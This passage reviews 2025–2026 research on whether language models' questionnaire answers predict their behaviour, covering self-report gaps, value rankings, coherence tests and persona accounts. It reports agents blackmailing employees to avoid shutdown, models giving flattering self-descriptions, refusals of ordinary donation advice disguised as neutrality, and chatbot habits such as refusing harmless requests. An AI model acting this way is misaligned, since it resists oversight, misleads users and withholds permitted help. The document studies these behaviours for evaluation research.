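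Researchers usually measure how well a model's answers predict its behaviour with a correlation, r. It is 1 if the answers predict the behaviour perfectly, 0 if the two are unrelated, and negative if the model tends to do the opposite of what its answers suggest. For comparison, people's self-reports predict their own behaviour only modestly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which broad personality traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour at more than about 0.20. A person's stated intention to do a specific thing correlates with doing it at about 0.47.

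The meaning of a correlation between models' answers and their behavior depends on what researchers compare. Comparing models shows whether those that describe themselves as cautious act more cautiously than the rest, while comparing situations shows whether a model's answers identify where it is most likely to misbehave. A model might rank those situations correctly and still describe itself as more cautious than it is.

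### A questionnaire written for models

Personality tests for people might fail on models simply because they ask about the wrong things. Contreras, in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this with 300 new items on habits that vary between chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers nobody asked for and agreeing too readily with users. The 25 models came from 17 developers and answered each item 30 times, always in a new conversation. Their ratings of the 240 items that were simple statements fell into five groups, which Contreras treated as traits:

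- responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- deference: staying within the request and withholding judgment
- guardedness: being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests
- boldness: being original, confident and opinionated
- verbosity: adding preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help

The questionnaire easily passed the usual internal checks. Items on the same trait gave consistent results, with a reliability of at least 0.93 out of 1, and the same five traits appeared in both halves of the data.

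To measure behaviour, Contreras had each model reply five times to 20 ordinary user requests. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these 2,500 replies for the five traits. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated all the replies except those from their own company's models. The table shows how well the sources agreed about which models had more of each trait.

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges | Reliability of people's ratings |
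|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

The average correlation between the models' self-reports and people's ratings of them was 0.09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. People's ratings agreed far more closely with those of AI judges. The models therefore differ in ways that observers can see, but their self-reports mostly don't reflect those differences.

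Noisy ratings can also lower a correlation. Even if the models described their verbosity perfectly, raters who disagreed about what counts as verbose would produce averages that were partly noise, and the correlation would fall below 1. Contreras estimated this noise by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into two random halves and checking how well the halves agreed. If the ratings have reliability R and the self-reports contain almost no noise, the highest correlation anyone can expect to observe is

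r₍max₎ = √R

For verbosity, R is 0.31, so the ceiling is about 0.56. The observed correlation of 0.40 is about 71 per cent of that, so models may describe their own verbosity fairly well. This is uncertain because there are only 25 models, and the confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity also hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12), though it predicted somewhat better how often the model offered further help (0.35).

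For guardedness, the same calculation makes the self-reports look worse. The correlation with self-report could have reached about 0.79, but it was slightly negative, even though people and AI judges largely agreed on which models were cautious. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

On responsiveness, self-reports matched the AI judges' scores (0.53) much better than people's (0.18). If all three sets of scores reflected a single quality, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should have been at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The shortfall suggests that the self-reports and the AI judges share something that people do not. Contreras tested whether this was a taste for long, heavily formatted or enthusiastic replies, but controlling for those features did not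 remove the link. Perhaps models learn similar ideas in training about what makes a good assistant, then use them both to describe themselves and to grade others.

The evidence for this shared element is weak. If there were no real difference between the two correlations, a gap this large would still appear about 4 per cent of the time, and Contreras did not correct for testing several traits. The shortfall from 0.31 could also be due to chance. Still, a company that checked self-reports only against AI judges would have concluded that this trait was well measured.

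Part of the gap between self-report and behaviour may come from the questionnaire's format. The questionnaire covered the same habits in 240 statements and in 60 short scenarios with four possible answers each, and the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders (average correlation −0.07). Replies to 20 requests are also a small sample of what a chatbot does.

### Does a model know anything about itself in particular?

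A model can correctly predict its own behavior without self-knowledge. Suppose a model predicts that it will abandon a correct answer under pressure more often in ethics than in arithmetic, and it does. If nearly all models behave that way, it could have made the same prediction using what it learned from its training text about AI assistants in general.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) designed their study, *Strangers to Themselves*, around this problem. They used nine existing evaluations of behaviour, covering areas including demographic bias, sycophancy, lying under pressure and rule-breaking by agents. They tested six small or mid-sized models, plus three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) both with and without reasoning, making 12 entries in total.

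Each evaluation covers many conditions, which in the sycophancy test are school and university subjects. The researchers measured how often the model dropped a correct answer in each subject after the user objected. They then asked the model to predict its rate for each condition and correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

As a control, the researchers asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". They also checked how well the average of the other models' answers about themselves predicted the model's behaviour. They did all this twice, first with only a description of the situation and then with the exact test questions.

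| Source of the prediction | Description only | Exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model's answers about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behavior no better than the control question about AI agents in general. The scores were 0.24 and 0.28, a difference small enough to be chance, so the general question isn't necessarily better. Without the control, the rise from 0.04 to 0.24 would have looked like evidence that models know themselves once a question is specific enough.

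The 0.35 in the last row is slightly inflated because averaging several models' answers cancels out some of their individual errors. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's predictions about itself with its own behaviour and with the other models' behaviour, without averaging the answers. The correlations were 0.27 and 0.25, so a model's predictions about itself fitted other models almost as well as they fitted the model itself.

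Giving a model a record of its own past behaviour improved its predictions, but a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, made better predictions from the same record (0.28 against 0.19). The best method used the average behaviour of the other models in each condition, with no input from the target model. That average correlated with the target model's behaviour at 0.53.

After the researchers removed everything that other models' behaviour could predict, answers based on the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with the model's own behaviour. This correlation may reflect a little self-knowledge or a careful reading of the questions.

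The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than their predictions for AI agents in general. The difference was still 9 points when they saw the exact questions. On a test of ability, where a high rate is good, asking about the model itself raised the prediction, so the models were not simply giving lower numbers for themselves. The shift resembles the social desirability bias that models show on personality tests. A developer who has to rely on a model's predictions would therefore do better to ask what AI agents in general would do.

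The study found no sign that the leading models were better at this than the smaller ones, though it could have missed a small advantage. The researchers also trained four models on records of each model's own behaviour. This improved narrow predictions of the kind used in training, but it also changed the models' behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training.

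### When the advice contradicts the questionnaire

In the two studies so far, the behaviour was sometimes only loosely related to the question. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) linked the two much more closely by turning questionnaire items into situations. The researchers first took statements from psychological tests of empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and reworded them to be about giving advice. For example, a statement about putting yourself in another person's shoes when you are upset with them became one about recommending this to others.

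From 155 such statements, the researchers produced 2,262 scenarios in which a user must choose between an action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. In one, the user has five minutes to book a dream trip to Iceland at a sale price but has not checked their savings or work schedule. Three people had to approve each scenario, and ten more chose the action they preferred. The researchers then had 25 models answer each scenario 20 times in free text and instructed them to recommend one action. Another model identified each reply's recommendation.

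They compared these recommendations with the models' ratings of the original statements. They used only scenarios in which fewer than 70 per cent of people agreed, because when one action is plainly right, a model can recommend it against its usual tendency without being inconsistent.

In a test of 25 models, a model's rank on an impulsiveness questionnaire often failed to predict its rank in scenarios where it could recommend an impulsive action. All 25 placed themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half of the time. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch, because a rating of 3 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular share of scenarios, and it is reasonable to recommend acting quickly in some situations that divide people.

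The models' advice was also uniform. Taubenfeld and colleagues measured agreement as the share of replies that recommended the more common action. In scenarios that split people about evenly, agreement averaged more than 91 per cent among a single model's replies and more than 83 per cent among ten models from different families. Ten coin tosses would average about 62 per cent on this measure. The instruction to choose one action probably hid some hedging, but it cannot explain why different models chose the same action. A user who asks a second chatbot for another opinion will often get the same advice.

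The researchers use this comparison as a diagnosis and do not argue that a chatbot should vary its advice to match the spread of human opinion. Even where at least eight of the ten people agreed, some leading models recommended the opposite action in 15 to 20 per cent of scenarios. For example, all ten people would have waited before booking the Iceland trip, but Grok 4 advised the user to book at once.

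People do not always act on their stated values either, so models need to be compared with people. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten American and Chinese models 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on requests for advice on Reddit. Each question had four options, written to express four of Schwartz's ten basic values. The models also filled in Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire. Forty-seven Americans each answered the same questionnaire and about 110 of the Reddit-based questions.

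The correlation between how highly respondents rated the values and how often they chose them was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Each correlation is based on ten values, so the difference between them means little. On this test, the models were about as inconsistent as the people.

However, the models' choices varied far less than people's. The correlation between any two models' choices was at least 0.99, while for pairs of people it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. When models behave this similarly, there are almost no differences in behaviour for a questionnaire to predict.

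The answer options may be responsible for some of this. The average model and the average person also chose almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. If the option written for one value was usually the most sensible advice, most respondents would choose it whatever they valued. That would make the models look more alike and weaken the link between their questionnaire answers and their choices.

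### When answers do predict behaviour

Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found a much closer match in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). They asked five leading models which of two possible donation recipients they preferred, covering every pair among 72 recipients. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of the two a user should donate to. For each model, the rankings from the two questions correlated at between 0.94 and 0.98.

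The models also refused to give donation advice more often when they had ranked the recipients low (0.57 to 0.83). A user who asks about a cause the model ranks low may therefore get a refusal where another user would get advice. The models often explained these refusals by citing neutrality or the user's right to decide, so the user would not learn that a preference was involved.

The same preferences barely affected how well the models worked. In one test, the models answered reading questions after being told that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. The model with the strongest link between preference and accuracy scored 88.9 per cent for its least preferred recipients and 89.5 per cent for its most preferred. Slama and colleagues found no effect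 on longer tasks that the models carried out as agents with tools, but they tested only ten recipients on those tasks and could have missed a small effect.

The preference question probably predicted the donation advice so well because the two prompts are nearly the same. Both require the model to choose between two named recipients, and the donation prompt described the decision as subjective. Answering a reading question correctly is a different kind of task, and training rewards models for doing it well regardless of who benefits.

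Kocielnik and colleagues tested how much it helps to ask about the specific behaviour being predicted. They gave 11 models four tasks: a card game that measures risk-taking, and tests of giving in to a majority, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. Before each task, the models answered either Big Five personality questions, such as whether they are cautious, or questions about the task, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully. The researchers repeated this for each model with different temperatures, random seeds, instructions and versions of the questionnaire, then checked whether the answers and behaviour were correlated.

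When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific items correlated with behaviour at 0.40 across the first three tasks, about as strongly as people's intentions correlate with their behaviour. The highest correlation for the Big Five on those tasks was about 0.07. But the model's earlier answers were still in its context when it began the task, so the researchers repeated the experiment with the questions and the task in separate conversations.

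| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to a majority | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The link between the models' answers about giving in to a majority and their behaviour vanished. Their answers stayed fairly similar between the two set-ups (0.59), but their behaviour did not (−0.02). Reading and answering the questions apparently changed what the models did next. Someone who gave a model a questionnaire and then tested it in the same chat could therefore mistake this influence for self-knowledge.

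On implicit bias, the behaviour was almost identical in the two set-ups (0.98), but the more strongly a model stated an intention to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its responses were. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this result based on research on people, but a developer who took the answers at face value would have drawn the wrong conclusion. With all four tasks combined, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link between answers and behaviour in separate conversations. Giving the models personas made their answers steadier but did not make their behaviour match them.

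Blandfort and Pawar also list two other studies as showing that stated values or preferences predict behaviour, but both inferred the values from something other than self-description. Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, used models' replies to tens of thousands of chat questions, each involving two values. An AI grader had scored how strongly each reply expressed the two values, and the researchers used the scores to rank each model's values. They then tested four models in longer conversations with an AI auditor that probed 20 pairs of values. The rankings predicted which value a model would favour better than chance, especially when the two were far apart in the ranking. They mostly failed to predict refusals, and the researchers describe the overall results as not very consistent.

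*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas to rank their values. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that another AI has faked test results, but reporting this would halt promising trials for dying patients. The researchers counted each choice as a win for the values behind it and used the wins to rank 16 values for each model. They then compared the rankings of 28 models with their scores on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests. Models that ranked privacy higher tended to resist harmful requests more (correlation 0.51), and models that ranked care higher tended to resist them less (−0.48).

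Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two values mattered more. The resulting rankings had weak negative correlations (−0.12 and −0.32, respectively) with the rankings inferred from the models' choices in dilemmas. Both models ranked privacy 14th out of 16 when asked, but first in the dilemmas. The study is therefore evidence for inferring a model's values from its choices rather than asking about them.

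Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, take the same approach to decisions under uncertainty. They ask a model how likely each outcome is and what it would decide, then work out how bad each kind of mistake would have to be for its decisions to make sense. For example, a model that puts the chance of an illness at 20 per cent and still recommends treatment is acting as if missing the illness were at least four times as bad as treating a healthy person.

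How well a model's answers predicted its behaviour depended mainly on how close the question was to the behaviour. Predictions worked best when the model chose between the same specific options in both, and worst when it described a general trait. Taubenfeld and colleagues built their scenarios from the questionnaire statements and still found a poor match, so relevance alone was not enough. A general statement about thinking before acting doesn't determine what to do about a flight sale that ends in five minutes, but a preference between two charities largely determines the advice about them.

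The behaviour also has to be steady enough to predict, and giving in to a majority was not. Part of the apparent disagreement comes from the baseline. Slama and colleagues did not test whether one model's preferences would predict another model's donation advice. If most models favour the same recipients, one model's preferences would predict another's advice, and the high correlations would be little evidence about any particular model. Someone who only wants to forecast the advice could still use them.

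Consistent answers don't guarantee matching behaviour either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking of outcomes to the choices of seven models. The ranking correctly predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices, but the paper still reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to predict how they would play the final round of several games. The most consistent errors were about how much money the model itself would end up with. Errors about the other player's money and the environment varied by game and model.

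The size of the gap between a model's answers and its behaviour depends partly on the method used to measure it. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), who studied 24 models, argue that most existing tests rely on forced choices, so their results also reflect the question format. Part of the gap may therefore come from forcing the model to choose.

### From hypothetical scenarios to agents

Most of these studies measured behaviour as text in a chat. An agent is a model connected through software to tools such as a web browser, a file system or an email account, so it can carry out tasks over many steps. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that a model's answers about hypothetical scenarios are unlikely to show how an agent built on it will act. They apply this criticism to Chiu and colleagues' dilemmas too, because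 the model's choice there is still a reply to a short description.

In a scenario that illustrates the problem, an AI at a technology company reads that the company will replace it tomorrow. In the questionnaire version, the model reads a few sentences explaining this and noting that the AI could secretly copy itself, then answers whether it would. A real agent would receive a mix of office material, including chat about lunch plans, a fire safety policy, a folder of files and a cheerful email about tomorrow's software update. Nothing in it would mention self-copying or identify the situation as a moral test.

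Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young identify four differences between the two cases:

- *Inputs.* A questionnaire states the relevant facts and draws attention to the moral issue. An agent has to find the facts among a mass of irrelevant material.
- *Outputs.* A questionnaire usually offers a few actions to choose from. An agent builds its own course of action from small steps, each of which may look harmless.
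- *Interaction.* A questionnaire normally ends after one reply. An agent sees the results of its actions and adjusts, so a problem may emerge only after many steps.
- *Internal processing.* The software around an agent prompts it to plan and gives it a memory, which can change how it arrives at a decision.

A questionnaire could still work if models could accurately predict what they would do under these conditions and reported it honestly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young see no good reason to assume either, and Blandfort and Pawar's results support their doubts. A developer also cannot solve the problem by testing one agent, because other companies can give the same model different tools and instructions.

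As evidence, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models usually refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried them out as agents. In another study, agents from all the leading developers blackmailed company employees to avoid being shut down, in up to 96 per cent of cases. These results show that agents can behave worse than chat tests suggest. They are less direct evidence about questionnaires, because nobody compared the agents' actions with what the same models had predicted they would do. Some of the other evidence concerns ability, such as findings that tools help a model answer more questions correctly, but an agent that can do more is not necessarily inclined to do harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and the question open.

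Blandfort and Pawar provide some of the missing comparison. Two of their evaluations tested whether agents broke the policies that governed their work. Models differed especially sharply in these two, so knowing about a particular model would have helped most there. Yet the models' predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at only 0.01 and 0.08. Showing them the start of each task raised these correlations to 0.11 and 0.22. Some of the failure may be because a long interaction is hard to predict from its start.

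Watching a model in similar situations did not always predict its behaviour better than asking it. Blandfort and Pawar ran the models through newly written scenarios of the same kind as the original tests, and behaviour in the two had an average correlation of only 0.14. The exception was a set of agent tests that included blackmail and leaking, where the correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.19 for the models' own predictions.

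## Is there a stable value system behind the answers?

A model's answers could fail to predict its behaviour because the model has no settled priorities, or because the questions describe its priorities badly. Researchers have proposed three accounts of what produces the answers: a coherent set of preferences, an ability to play many characters, and a default character that is firm on some subjects and loose on others.

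### One ranking of everything

The best-known case for a value system is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), by a team led by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. They argue that large models' preferences are consistent with one another, increasingly so as models become more capable, and shouldn't be treated as isolated answers.

To test this, they wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. Since 500 outcomes make almost 125,000 pairs, they used software to pick the most informative pairs, mainly those whose outcomes seemed close in value and had appeared in few comparisons.

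The researchers then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model prefers it. A single set of numbers can represent someone's choices only if the choices are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Because real choices waver, the method treats each utility as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The predicted probability of choosing outcome 1 over outcome 2 is

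P = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose outcome 1 about 84 per cent of the time. When the fitted numbers also predict choices that the researchers held back, the preferences are coherent in this sense.

The predictions grew more accurate as models got larger. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activations. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named their own top-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's ranking stayed much the same in seven languages, with different answer labels, and in the middle of long software logs.

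The most widely noticed result concerned the value of lives. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people:

U(N) = a ln N + b

If two countries have the same a, the model is indifferent between N₁ lives in one and N₂ in the other when N₁/N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁)/a). With a = 1, a gap of 2.3 between the b values makes ten lives in one country worth one in the other, which was roughly GPT-4o's rate between the United States and Japan. GPT-4o also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly, and they conclude that value systems have emerged "in a meaningful sense".

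### Can a forced choice create a preference?

Khan and colleagues suspected that the ranking of countries came from the answer format. They had GPT-4o compare lives in the same 11 countries on two scales, one with a neutral midpoint and one without. GPT-4o chose "no preference" in every comparison when the midpoint was available, and a hierarchy of countries appeared only when it wasn't. They averaged ratings instead of fitting curves, so they reproduced the unequal treatment but did not test the ten-to-one figure.

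The low rate of cycles does not refute this objection. Suppose a model is indifferent between countries and settles ties alphabetically. It will choose Brazil over China, China over Japan, and Brazil over Japan. These choices are transitive, and a utility function will fit them perfectly, but the ranking reflects alphabetical order rather than any preference between the countries.

Mazeika and colleagues address part of the problem. They found that models often express indifference by always choosing the same letter. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders, but it consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split, which made the utilities fit much better. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter condition, under which two labels for the same alternative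 must get the same probability. But neither procedure would detect a model that breaks ties by something in the outcomes themselves, as in the alphabetical example.

A neutral answer doesn't prove indifference either, since post-training may have taught GPT-4o to say that all lives are equal. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) offer a way to separate strong preferences from weak ones. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends", which made up 48 to 100 per cent of each model's answers. They then dropped these neutral answers and ranked the values using only the decisive ones. For many models, this ranking matched forced choices in dilemmas better than a ranking based on forced comparisons did. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation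 fell to around zero or below, because many models then made few decisive choices.

So forced-choice questions probably elicit some preferences that a model would also express if it were free not to choose, and others that appear only because it has to pick. At least for GPT-4o, the ranking of people's lives by country looks like the second kind.

### Harder tests of coherence

If a model with real preferences prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this principle in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and added three weaker and three stronger versions of each, for a total of seven versions per outcome. They compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. As the outcome improves, the share of comparisons it wins should never fall.

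Across 16 set-ups, the models met this standard for an average of 59.5 per cent of the ladder-and-statement combinations, with a range from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent. When they compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they identified the higher one as better 97 per cent of the time.

The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. Most of the curves rose overall, and a steadily rising line fitted them closely (R² averaged 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit). The test is lenient in one way, because a model passes if it rejects all seven versions every time. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its curves were notably flat, so its score may come partly from choices that the ladders were too weak to change.

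The middle-sized GPT-5.4 model was the most coherent, scoring 54 per cent without reasoning and 74 per cent with it. The smallest scored 25 and 58 per cent, and the largest 41 and 59 per cent. Reasoning helped more than size did, as the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. The comparison by size is complicated because developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, which may pass on some coherence or even add to it. Three models from one company can't overturn a trend across 23, but they show that a bigger model isn't necessarily more coherent.

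*Utility Engineering* also assumes that any inconsistency is noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption on seven open models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. In one task, the models repeatedly chose which of two people a runaway car should kill. GPT-OSS 20B chose to kill a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured killing the old woman rather than the athlete. For nearly every model and task, such inconsistencies were too large to be explained by a single ranking with independent random noise.

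Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several rankings, each of them consistent. Suppose it uses one of three with equal probability:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

If a model answers from one of three rankings (A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B), each equally likely, it will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, B over C two-thirds of the time, and C over A two-thirds of the time. Its overall preferences are circular even though each ranking is consistent. This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, and the researchers call their version a "parliament of thoughts".

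Their fitted model needed the equivalent of almost five rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices about the car, but only one for Gemma 4 31B's. Extra rankings aren't necessarily separate sets of values, because they can also come from patchy knowledge or inconsistent rules of thumb. The fitted model also needed almost five for OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two US cities has more people, even though that question has a right answer.

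A value system should also guide behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, seven models wrote essays, translations and other texts for a competition where winning would supposedly secure funding for some outcome. Only 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance, did judges prefer texts written for an outcome the model ranked high over texts written for one it ranked low. The models could do better work. When the prompt urged them to try hard, judges preferred the resulting texts 77 per cent of the time.

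### A performer with many parts

*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) recommends describing a chatbot as playing a role, so that people can use everyday psychological language about the role without implying that the model has human characteristics it lacks. Shanahan's summary of this position, *Large Language Models*, adds that a model may be playing many roles at once.

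*Role-Play with Large Language Models* compares a model's character to the hidden object in a game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and then answers questions about it, but a model that agrees to do this never settles on one. At each point many objects fit its answers so far, and every new answer rules some of them out. Likewise, the model begins with a range of possible characters, and the conversation narrows them down. If this is right, the early answers to a questionnaire help determine which character gives the later ones, and the questionnaire does not uncover opinions that were already in place.

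Some of the best evidence for this view comes from *Utility Engineering* itself. Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B that it was a particular politician and fitted utilities to the choices it made in each role. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. One model can therefore produce quite different rankings, so a well-fitting ranking describes whichever character the model was playing.

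*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) did something similar with preferences among 6,000 tasks. It fitted separate utilities for the ordinary Assistant and for six personas, including an evil one, a slacker and a mathematician. No two of the seven sets of utilities correlated at more than 0.51. The study treated personas that correlated above 0.75 as redundant, so the selection probably made the differences larger than they would be for a random set of characters.

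A model's answers can still be consistent, just as an actor who plays the same part every night is predictable. Most users never ask a chatbot to play a different part, so the practical question is how steady its usual one is.

### A default character, firm in places

Marks and colleagues attribute values to the Assistant character. On this view, post-training makes the Assistant the default character without removing the others. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found a direction in models' internal activations that corresponds to the Assistant. A model's position along this direction was "somewhat fragile". Deliberate prompts could push the model away from the Assistant, and it could also drift away during certain ordinary conversations.

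The default character is also more consistent on some subjects than on others. In the ladder test, Claude Opus 4.6 behaved coherently in 93 per cent of cases about life and species without reasoning, and in 100 per cent with it. On religion, the figures were 43 and 47 per cent. Across models, coherence was also low on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues point out that the training text contains much more disagreement about religion and freedom than about the value of life, so the models may be reproducing that disagreement. Random noise would have affected all subjects about equally. Moore and colleagues had found similar unevenness between topics in Llama 3.

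It is less clear that post-training creates the firmness. The pre-trained version of GLM-4.5 passed only 10 per cent of the ladder tests, while the post-trained version passed 71 to 80 per cent. But the researchers took the pre-trained model's answers from its probabilities, which almost never tie, and the post-trained model's answers from counts of its replies, which often tie. Ties count as passes, so the comparison favours the post-trained model. A steadily rising line fitted the pre-trained model's choices just as well, and Moore and colleagues found pre-trained models more consistent than the assistants built from them.

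### Which answers should move together?

All the tests so far measure whether a model's choices are consistent with each other. Psychological questionnaires also rely on answers to certain questions being correlated across respondents. For example, people who say they enjoy parties also tend to say they talk a lot, but they are not especially likely to say they keep a tidy desk.

Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden dimensions that could produce such patterns. In the simplest version, with all quantities on a standard scale, a person's answer to item i is

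xᵢ = λᵢf + eᵢ

where f is the person's position on the hidden factor, λᵢ (the loading) is how strongly the item depends on it, and eᵢ is everything else. If the factor is the only thing two items share, their correlation is the product of their loadings. Items about parties and talking with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. An item about preferring silence, with a loading of −0.6, should correlate with the party item at −0.48.

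Psychologists add answers into a single score for extraversion because those answers correlate in large samples of people. The same correlations may not appear in models. If they don't, the score doesn't measure extraversion in models.

Dorner and colleagues found in 2023 that models agreed with opposite statements. This was an early sign of trouble, because agreement with one statement should go with disagreement with its opposite. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sühr and colleagues then showed that models' answers lack the structure the tests were built to find in people.

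Serapio-García and colleagues reported a more positive result in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, published in a journal in 2025. They found that models can produce stable personality profiles and take on distinct personalities on request. The two results are compatible, because Plisiecki and colleagues class this work with studies that use models to simulate people or personas. A model trained on a great deal of writing about people may well have learned that sociable characters are usually talkative, and reproduce that pattern when it plays them. The questionnaire is therefore a reasonable check on how well a model plays a character, but it does not establish that the same traits distinguish one company's default assistant from another's.

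### One component behind 45 questionnaires

To find out what distinguishes models, Plisiecki and colleagues gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, emotion, thinking style, values and wellbeing, with nearly 1,400 items in total. Each request contained one item, and the model replied with a number.

For each questionnaire, the researchers computed one score per model, weighting the items to capture the main way the models differed. They then applied principal component analysis to the 45 scores. This method, which is related to factor analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the next best, and so on. If the questionnaires measured unrelated things, the largest component would account for less than a tenth of the variation by chance.

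The largest component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance, the second for 12.0 per cent and the third for 6.8 per cent. Scores on 32 of the 45 questionnaires correlated with the first component at more than 0.5, either positively or negatively. The correlation was 0.95 for the empathy questionnaire, 0.94 for mindfulness and 0.91 for the need for firm answers. If the empathy and mindfulness scores had only this component in common, they would still correlate at about 0.89. If a chart shows that one model is more empathetic, mindful and open-minded than another, those three differences might therefore reflect a single underlying difference.

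The researchers named it the Pinocchio dimension, and used three methods to find out what it reflects.

The analysis began with the vocabulary of the items. Statements about dizziness, trembling, sadness and grief tended to have high positions on the component, but word meanings explained only about 7 per cent of the differences between items.

They also told the models to answer as a typical human instead of leaving the respondent's identity open. This reduced disagreement between models much more on some items than on others, and the reduction was especially large on items about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. Apparently the models agreed fairly well on what a person would say about these experiences, but not on whether to claim them for themselves. A score built from the items where disagreement shrank had a correlation of 0.86 with the component.

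Finally, three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated 300 items for six properties, two of which had a clear independent link with the component. Models at the high end more readily endorsed statements about an inner life (standardised coefficient 0.23) and less readily endorsed statements that make the respondent look good (−0.41). Models at the low end tended to deny inner experience and describe themselves favourably.

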